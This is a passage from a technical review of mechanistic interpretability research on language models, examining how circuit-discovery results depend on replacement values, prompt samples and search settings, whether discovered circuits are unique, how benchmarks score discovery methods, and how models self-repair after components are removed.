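Wang and colleagues described their circuit as edges between components at particular token positions, so the test closest to their claim replaces edges at specific positions. With averages as replacements, the median score on this test was well over 100%. The circuit alone then gives a larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the full model does, presumably because the test disables connections that reduce this difference. Variengien's test of the same circuit, which fed other sentences into all outside paths, left only 22% to 50% of the logit difference. One could therefore conclude from Variengien's test that the circuit misses most of the behaviour, and from the other that it overshoots.

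Smaller details also affected the score, which rose steadily with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages and was higher when the sentence named the two people in one order than in the other. The score also depends on whether one divides the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, as Wang and colleagues did, or averages the ratios from individual sentences. If the full model has a logit difference of only 0.02 on a sentence and the circuit has 0.5, that sentence scores 2,500% and can dominate an average of ratios. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by averaging ratios, and some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

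Such outliers are due more to division by small numbers than to the circuit. But the middle half of the sentences also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model much better on average than on many individual sentences.

Values from another input can also push the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced everything in the model with averages, it got about a third of the answers right, as guessing would. When they used values from a prompt about another athlete, it got none right, because they always chose an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with these values and did far better with averages. The original study was looking for the place where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the whole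 circuit, so the low score does not refute it.

### Noise and replaced words

Zhang and Nanda had already shown in 2023 that such choices affect which components a search finds. They compared adding noise to a word's embedding with replacing the word. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they restored groups of five neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits Meng and colleagues' view that the model recalls facts in its early and middle MLPs. When they replaced the subject with a different one, the peak almost disappeared. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

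They ran the same comparison on the indirect-object task, replacing or adding noise to only the second "John" and restoring one head at a time. A head counted as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured probability, replacing the name found three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of two duplicate-token heads, while adding noise found two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head. With the name replaced, measuring the logit difference instead of probability found both negative name movers rather than one. No version found more than one of the three main name movers, which is a reason to trace paths as well as patch whole heads.

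Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. Head 0.10 usually attends from the second "John" to the first, but noise largely removed this pattern. The head then appeared to hurt performance on the task, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing words gave a sharper peak than noise did.

### The same procedure on different data

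Even with every choice fixed, the result depends on the prompts used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, on the indirect-object task and the task of choosing a later year. For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

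Each exact score is the true effect for its pair of inputs, so the variation between scores is not measurement error. Averages are still useful. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, and an edge with a strong effect will still rank near the top. But when a procedure keeps only the edges above a cutoff, a small change in the average can add or remove an edge near the cutoff.

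To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement, and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Task | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
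|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect objects | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Later year | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect objects | 0.39 | 66% |

The average index over all models and tasks was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task for which they list results, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small reaches it.

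The last column shows that several of the unstable circuits in the Llama models disagree with the full model on most prompts. They would fail a faithfulness test anyway, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that pass one. Stability also depended on how the data changed. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the index was 0.86 for fresh datasets from the same generator and 0.88 for paraphrased prompts, and the circuits disagreed with the model on only about 15% of prompts.

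Changing the search settings on fixed data also had large effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found 28 edges for the later-year task. Another version, which took the median of the scores instead of their sum and used values from another input instead of averages, found 10 edges, only three of which were among the 28. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

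The circuits found by different searches still seem to share a small core of edges and differ in the rest. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, including one from head 9.9 to the logits.

### Do different circuits compute different things?

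*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with few edges in common may still do the same job in the same way. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture of the bands. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of the five sources, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

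In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, but two circuits from the same band had an index of only 0.39. Changing the band therefore altered the circuit little more than drawing a new sample from the same band did.

To test what the differing edges do, the researchers started with the edges common to all five sources and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where ACDC had found the edges and by 0.733 on the others. In the smallest model, the gain on the other bands was 81% as large. In every model but the smallest, the edges selected for at least three of the five sources closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuit.

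In the original models, they also replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt with a different target. In the four larger models, the output switched to that prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts used words of similar frequency made almost no difference.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on the first token. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. Components found for only one rule gave no benefit on the other.

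The evidence for a shared computation is good but incomplete. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger number of edges in the rare-word circuits. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so the comparison could miss cases where circuits use the same edge at different positions.

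The study also shows how much the choice between nodes and edges matters. Keeping all outgoing edges of every component in the common core, including edges ACDC had rejected, raised the core's accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 compared with keeping only the selected edges. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for the indirect-object circuit, where edges scored higher, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for this choice.

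### A result that seems to disagree

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. The study crossed seven choices: the scoring method, the replacement value, the kind of counterfactual sentence, the performance measure, the rule for choosing the circuit's size, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that would run, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule.

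The study tested whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it is distributed. Two randomly chosen combinations of test choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41% of the combinations, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, produced by 28%, to late layers.

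The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.04, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, with most near one extreme or the other. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an index of only 0.001. The sizes Mahale reports imply that about 47% of pairs could not have exceeded 0.04 whichever edges they contained, so much of the apparent lack of overlap is due to differences in size. Mahale reports a similar problem with the statements. Among circuits of equal size, they differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. The 27% rate is much lower than 73%, but still too high for two auditors to rely on reaching the same conclusion.

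Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, by recording which sentences each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences on average. Some agreement arises by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the two sets of results were unrelated. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The result was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not samples from a set of equivalent ones, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had suggested.

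The two studies conflict less than this conclusion implies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits from a single procedure, and nearly all of them keep at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's comparison includes circuits that barely work. A third of them have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, close to chance for a choice between two names. Circuits with near-chance accuracy will get unrelated sets of sentences right, whatever mechanism the full model uses.

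Kappa was also below 0.05 for the large circuits, whose accuracy reached 95%. This result is harder to dismiss, and it shows that the circuits don't fail on the same sentences. But two circuits could share their main mechanism and still make different mistakes if each omits different minor edges.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that its circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. This is much higher than 60.3%, but it is about what chance would produce given the circuits' average accuracy, which was between 0.88 and 0.96 depending on the model. If two circuits were each right 88% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 79\%$ of examples. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 92%. Kappa could therefore be near zero in these models too. The case for a shared computation has to rest on the experiments that transfer edges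 and exchange internal states.

Neither study compared circuits of similar size and high accuracy, found with different methods and replacement values, to test whether the edges unique to one can perform the same function as those unique to another. That comparison would settle the question.

### Does each test define its own claim?

Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement value partly defines the task, not that only one of the possible tests is correct. A circuit tested with averages over sentences that all call for a name only has to select between names, but one tested with zeros also has to determine that the answer is a name.

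Whether an edge looks necessary can depend on what replaces its value. For example, one transformer compiled from code, whose algorithm is therefore known, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the token's position. Positions are the same in all inputs of equal length, so replacing the edge's value with one from another such input changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. Setting the value to zero erases the position, which makes the edge look essential.

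This explains why ACDC had seemed to do poorly on compiled models when it used replacement values from other inputs. The reference circuits included edges needed only when the replacement values are zeros, so ACDC's circuits and the reference circuits were both correct, but for different replacement values. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuits appropriate to the replacement value, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly.

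This view fits the definition by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which makes the input pairs and the output measure part of the hypothesis. But two random samples of prompts from the same distribution test the same claim, so if they lead to different circuits, at least part of the difference is estimation error. Errors in gradient-based scores can also change the circuit without changing the claim. And some tests don't match the claim. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who specify a circuit by its edges should test edges, and those who specify token positions should test those positions.

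If each setting defines its own claim, the claims are also narrower. "These 26 heads perform the task" then describes only how much of the average logit difference remains when researchers replace the other heads' outputs with certain averages at certain positions. To support the broader statement, researchers need to show that it holds under other reasonable settings.

Mahale proposes that researchers list the defensible settings in advance and report what share of them supports the most common conclusion. A regulatory filing would require at least 80%. Deciding which settings belong on the list is difficult. If some of them define different tasks, a low share may mean only that the list mixes several questions.

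### Circuits certified over a continuous range

All the tests described so far check a finite number of inputs and replacement values, so they may miss failures at others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses software that proves properties of neural networks to rule out such failures within a chosen range.

They define two guarantees. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to the pixels of an image, while the parts outside the circuit have fixed values. It is patching-robust if the input stays fixed and the replacement values vary instead. For a network $f$, a circuit $C$, reference inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and a region $Z$ of counterfactual inputs, patching robustness requires

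$$\| f_C(x_j \mid h(z)) - f(x_j) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x_j \text{ and every } z \in Z,$$

where $h(z)$ stands for the values that the parts outside the circuit take on $z$. This is an ordinary patching test with every counterfactual input in the region tried at once.

To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network. The copy receives the reference input, while the full network runs on $z$ and supplies the values for everything outside the circuit. A verification program then tries to prove that no $z$ in the region makes the outputs differ by more than $\delta$. To find a circuit, they start with all components and remove them one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

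The table compares the resulting circuits with those the same search finds using zeros or averages. It gives the percentage of circuits that stay within the tolerance over the whole region, and the average size and search time for the certified circuits.

| Images | Zeros | Averages | Certified | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 66 filters | 90 minutes |
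| Digits (MNIST) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 17 neurons | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 34 filters | 48 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 5 filters | 3 minutes |

The procedure guarantees the 100% because it never removes a component without a proof. The more informative results are that many circuits found by testing sampled inputs fail somewhere in the region, and that the certified circuits are about the same size. For input robustness, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling held throughout the region.

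Certification can also improve the search for a circuit. In an ordinary test, adding a component to a faithful circuit can break it, for example when the component normally cancels against one that is still missing. A search that removes components one at a time may therefore stop too early. Hadad and colleagues proved that adding components can't break the circuit if three conditions hold. The circuit must have both guarantees, the region of replacement values must contain the region of inputs, and any mixture of internal values from different inputs in the larger region must also be able to arise from a single input there. The search then ends with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed. The condition on mixtures is demanding, since patching often creates combinations that no single input produces.

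So far the method works only for small image classifiers, like those used in verification software competitions. Verification is too slow for current large models, and Hadad and colleagues did not certify a circuit in a language model. The choice of region would also be less natural for a language model. Small changes in brightness give a continuous range of similar images, but sentences don't vary continuously between one about Mary and one about Alice. A verifier could cover all the embeddings between the two names, but most of them wouldn't correspond to any word.

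## Whether the paths found are the only ones that would pass

Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit reproduces a small network's output over a whole range of inputs, but the same might be provable of a quite different circuit. Different tests can select different circuits, and several circuits can also pass the same test on the same model and inputs. Collecting more prompts doesn't settle which of them is right, since they may all agree with the model on every possible input.

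### Two copies and an OR

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which calls for stricter statistical standards in the field, gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input $X$ that is either 0 or 1, and the output is the logical OR of A and B. To test a circuit, one sets the nodes outside it to zero. The table shows what each possible circuit outputs.

| Nodes kept | $X = 0$ | $X = 1$ | $X = 0$, A set to 1 | $X = 0$, B set to 1 |
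|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B (the full model) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for $X = 0$ and $X = 1$ show the ordinary faithfulness test, which A alone, B alone and the pair all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break it, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged. Interventions on single nodes do distinguish the pair from either node alone. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the model output 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0. Only the pair matches the model in every column, so preferring the smallest circuit would have excluded the complete answer here.

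The tie also depends on using zeros. In path patching, the counterfactual input can be 1 while the reference input is 0. Keeping only the path through A then gives an output of 1 instead of 0. If both orders are equally common, the hypothesis that only A matters scores 50% and no longer passes.

The five identical voters are a harder case. If the counterfactual input reverses their votes, any three of them pass a path-patching test. Reversing one of those three votes as well rules out the set, because the circuit loses its majority while the full model keeps one. But sets of four still pass after any single reversal, and rejecting them requires reversing two votes at once. *The Dead Salmons* shows that adding interventions can never enlarge the set of circuits that match the model exactly. It also acknowledges that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate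 the candidates.

### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues measured the problem in networks small enough to examine completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit with all other nodes and edges removed, and 85 circuits made no errors.

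For each of the 85 circuits, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates. A reading counted as valid if each neuron's activations could be split into a 0 group and a 1 group that matched the output of some gate applied to the neuron's inputs. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions did not single out one algorithm here, though this kind of intervention does resolve the OR example.

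As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates, presumably because it left the network less spare capacity.

These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat. The search did not discard circuits that merely add a useless edge to a smaller one, so the 85 circuits are not all rival mechanisms. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and a function on four inputs is easy to match. But the result does not depend on such a simple dataset. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Each also works when the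 untouched earlier layers supply its input, so the whole network has at least that many.

### Circuits with few shared edges in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to one already found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used gradient descent to learn which edges of GPT-2 small to keep, with all other edges set to zero. The search favours small circuits that perform the task and whose removal stops the rest of the model from performing it. After finding one circuit, the researchers repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

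On the indirect-object task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the actual overlap is very small but about double that. Across the other tasks, the index was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Without the penalty, two runs on the indirect-object task had an index of 18.5%, so a researcher who only changes the random seed would underestimate how different working circuits can be.

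Chen and colleagues' own measurements give reason to doubt their conclusion that many separate mechanisms for the task are active in the model during normal operation. If the two circuits were independent mechanisms, as A and B are in the OR example, removing one should leave the other working. But removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. Either the few shared edges are vital, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

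The smallest circuit Chen and colleagues found suggests that a circuit can do the task in a way the full model does not. Twenty searches with the penalty produced circuits that had 11 edges in common. They stress how few this is, but 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly share none. The 11 edges alone still gave over 90% accuracy. Removing more edges left a chain of three, which runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value of head 10.7, and then to the output. This chain was right 86.7% of the time.

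Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally work against the correct answer by lowering the logits of names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, no edge feeds its queries or keys, so its attention cannot depend on the names and presumably spreads over the whole sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more. "Mary" would then score higher because it occurs less often, without any of the steps that Wang and colleagues traced.

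Chen and colleagues also show that no single one of the three edges is necessary. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing one edge from a chain is enough to break it, so the larger drop must come from other routes that use the same edges. When they banned all three edges, the search never exceeded 80% accuracy on the mixed sentences, but it succeeded when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks.

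Fewer alternative circuits pass a stricter test. Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, replaces the values of removed edges with values from another input. When its circuits only had to get the task right, the least similar pair for indirect objects had an index of 6.4%. When they had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest index was 34%. The replacement value seems to matter as well. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. With values from another input, 29% of the edges found in any run appeared in every run, compared with 4% when the replacement values were zeros. Even the overlaps of 34% and 29% are far below the full overlap expected if only one circuit could pass.

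### What the non-uniqueness theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues add a theorem about the existence of faithful circuits with little overlap. It treats removing an edge as subtracting one term from the residual stream, ignores normalisation, and assumes that the effects of the edges on the logits approximately add up. Let $c_i(x, t)$ be the amount that edge $i$ adds to the logit of token $t$ on prompt $x$. The theorem assumes that two sets of edges, $S_1$ and $S_2$, overlap little and have nearly the same total effect:

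$$\left| \sum_{i \in S_1} c_i(x, t) - \sum_{i \in S_2} c_i(x, t) \right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and token } t.$$

It also assumes that the model's top logit leads the next one by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, and that pruning changes no logit by more than $\delta$, where $\delta < \gamma/2$. Both circuits therefore give the same top answers as the full model.

These assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. One is that there are two circuits with little overlap, and another is that their logits are close to the model's. The theorem shows what follows if a model has this redundancy, but it doesn't show that a trained model has it.

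A counting argument in the proof is meant to show that matching pairs must exist. It divides the space of possible effects into small cells. If circuits sufficiently outnumber cells, some cell must contain two circuits with little overlap. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof treats each head and each MLP as one removable part. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, so it has at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Each logit on each prompt at least doubles the bound on the number of cells. Even if only the logits of the two names are counted, 78 prompts are enough to make this bound as large as the number of circuits, and the argument no longer guarantees a matching pair. Also, two circuits in the same cell match each other but may not match the model. The case against uniqueness in language models therefore depends on the experiments.

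### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, returned to exhaustive testing, this time in pretrained language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models were given questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and gave them the values they take when the model is asked only for the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate step to the answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

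Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the right answer's logit had a smaller lead. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was less than 4, compared with 4 of 13 where it was larger. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, and one of the three models had both the largest leads and the fewest alternatives.

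Arithmetic alone would produce some of this pattern. If the neurons' effects add up and all point the same way, two disjoint subsets can each overturn a lead only if the whole group moves the logits by more than twice that lead. A small lead makes this condition easier to meet, whatever the neurons represent. The effects in these groups were roughly additive, though the combined effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Yavuz's experiment identifies neurons that can change the answer, whereas a faithfulness test checks whether neurons are enough to preserve it.

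A companion experiment on capital cities shows that finding many alternatives may mean little. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, and for 8 of the 10 questions, disjoint subsets of these neurons could each produce half of that effect. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The subsets were therefore different ways to remove a nearly constant contribution.

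### Recovering a circuit that researchers put there

A discovery method is easiest to judge on a model built to have a known circuit. Tracr's compiled models are an easy test because they have almost no interactions. InterpBench instead trains transformers to implement a given circuit. For the benchmark in *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a model that identifies indirect objects through a known circuit. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

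No such answer key exists for ordinary models. There, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes from each ranking and measure

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk,$$

where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. The best possible value is 0. The table compares the two measures for indirect objects.

| Method | Known edges (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
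|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, other input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, moving internal activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of vectors, no patching | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

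Several methods recover the known circuit fairly well, but a method's score there does not reliably predict its scores in the other columns. Exact edge patching is the worst method on the known circuit but the best on GPT-2 small. Comparing the vectors that components write and read recovers the known edges as well as EAP-IG does, yet in Qwen its circuits are hardly better than random ones. With attribution patching, replacing activations with averages works better on the known edges than replacing them with values from another input, but worse on both ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues expected values from another input to do better on CMD, because the test of the finished circuit uses the same kind of replacement. Part of their advantage may therefore come from this match between the search and the test.

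The score of 0.28 for exact patching is odd. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the separate effects of edges predict their joint effects badly. But random noise pulls a score towards 0.5, whereas 0.28 means that the method usually ranked true edges below false ones. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72. The cause must be systematic, so the separate testing of edges is the more likely reason.

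Both measures have limitations. The first measure comes from a single trained model. CMD weights every value of $k$ equally, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges contribute only a tenth of the range, although researchers usually publish circuits of this size. Neither measure can show whether other circuits would also pass. Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks with an answer key assume there is one right circuit. That assumption is reasonable for a model built to contain one, but it leaves open how a method behaves when a model contains two.

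*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, where combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. This fits the view that separate searches agree on a small core and differ elsewhere. It may also mean that the winners report the part that several working circuits share, which is not necessarily a working circuit itself.

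### Six circuits against an ideal

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compares compiled and discovered circuits using the same three statistical tests it applied to the induction circuit. Equivalence means that the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. Independence means that the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's performance. Minimality means that every edge in the circuit matters more than randomly added edges do.

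| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of "x" (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for indirect objects and later years, fail every test, while the induction and documentation circuits come from much smaller models. The two failing circuits are not arbitrary, since they were more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. But they do contain surplus parts, since removing about half of the edges from the later-year circuit, or a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, hardly changed its faithfulness.

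Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes whenever the data fail to show a difference. The researchers did not study how often a bad circuit would pass. A circuit may fail because it is wrong or because the model has no circuit of the ideal kind. In the OR example, no circuit meets all three ideals when zeros replace the missing nodes. If only A is removed, B can still do the task, so A does not contain everything responsible. A and B together do, but then either one is superfluous. Compiled models pass because their code gives each step one place, but there is no reason to expect a trained model with backup heads to be organized this way.

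### What can narrow the field

A set of paths can be sufficient without being unique, so finding other sets that pass would not refute path claims in the narrow form that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give them. But the common claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism for a task needs evidence against alternative sets of paths.

Some researchers may not need that evidence. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. An explanation that predicts and controls a model well could be good enough on the same grounds, but only if its rivals make the same predictions for every experiment one cares about. Rival circuits often make different predictions about what happens when someone edits the model.

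A simplicity rule is useful for discarding surplus edges from a circuit, but much less useful for choosing between circuits of similar size. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity was not enough to identify a single explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a quite different explanation.

Extra experiments are the better remedy. An experimenter can search again with a penalty on the edges already found, as Chen and colleagues did, and then intervene where the resulting circuits predict different outputs. Requiring circuits to match the model's full output distribution, with replacement values from real inputs, should rule out many candidates before those interventions. *The Dead Salmons* also recommends running the same search on copies of the model with random weights. If it finds equally good circuits there, the competing circuits reflect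 the search's flexibility more than anything the model learned. Twenty random copies are enough for a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

When several circuits survive, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them. In the OR example, the finding would be that either node is enough. Someone who reported only A might delete it expecting to remove the behaviour, but the model's behaviour would not change.

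## When patching changes how the model works

If a behaviour survives the removal of a component, another component may have been doing the same work all along, as in the OR example, or may have started doing it only after the removal. Patching tests assume that unpatched components respond to patched values as they would in an ordinary run. This assumption is less safe in path patching, which mixes activations from two inputs in one run, so later components can receive combinations that no single input produces.

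Suppose the two-layer example network receives only the inputs 1 and 2. Then $f_1$ normally receives only 3 or 6, but patching the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$ gives it 5. If we replaced $z^2$ with $9z - 18$, the network would give the same outputs on both inputs, because $f_1$ would still return 9 for 3 and 36 for 6. For 5, it would return 27 instead of 25, so the patched output would be 30 instead of 28. Another function could match on both inputs but return 1,000 for 5, which would make the path look very important.

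### Layers that compensate

After Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads took over most of their function. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for such self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model, using 1,209 factual prompts. It measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that logit, with the normalisation scale held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and all later layers are recomputed.

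For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a useful layer should also harm the layers that rely on it. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 added more to the logit than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation, and almost all of the compensation came from MLPs.

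Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Weaker suppression and a backup head taking over affect how the scores should be read in different ways. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component then lowers the logit by only 0.3. The later component is working as usual, so 0.3 fairly measures the early one's overall contribution, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it. A backup head contributes little until the main head is gone, so the total effect understates what the main head does in an ordinary run. Both responses occur in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for the missing name movers to the two negative name movers.

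### Single heads and the normalisation step

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when the head's output comes from unrelated text, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

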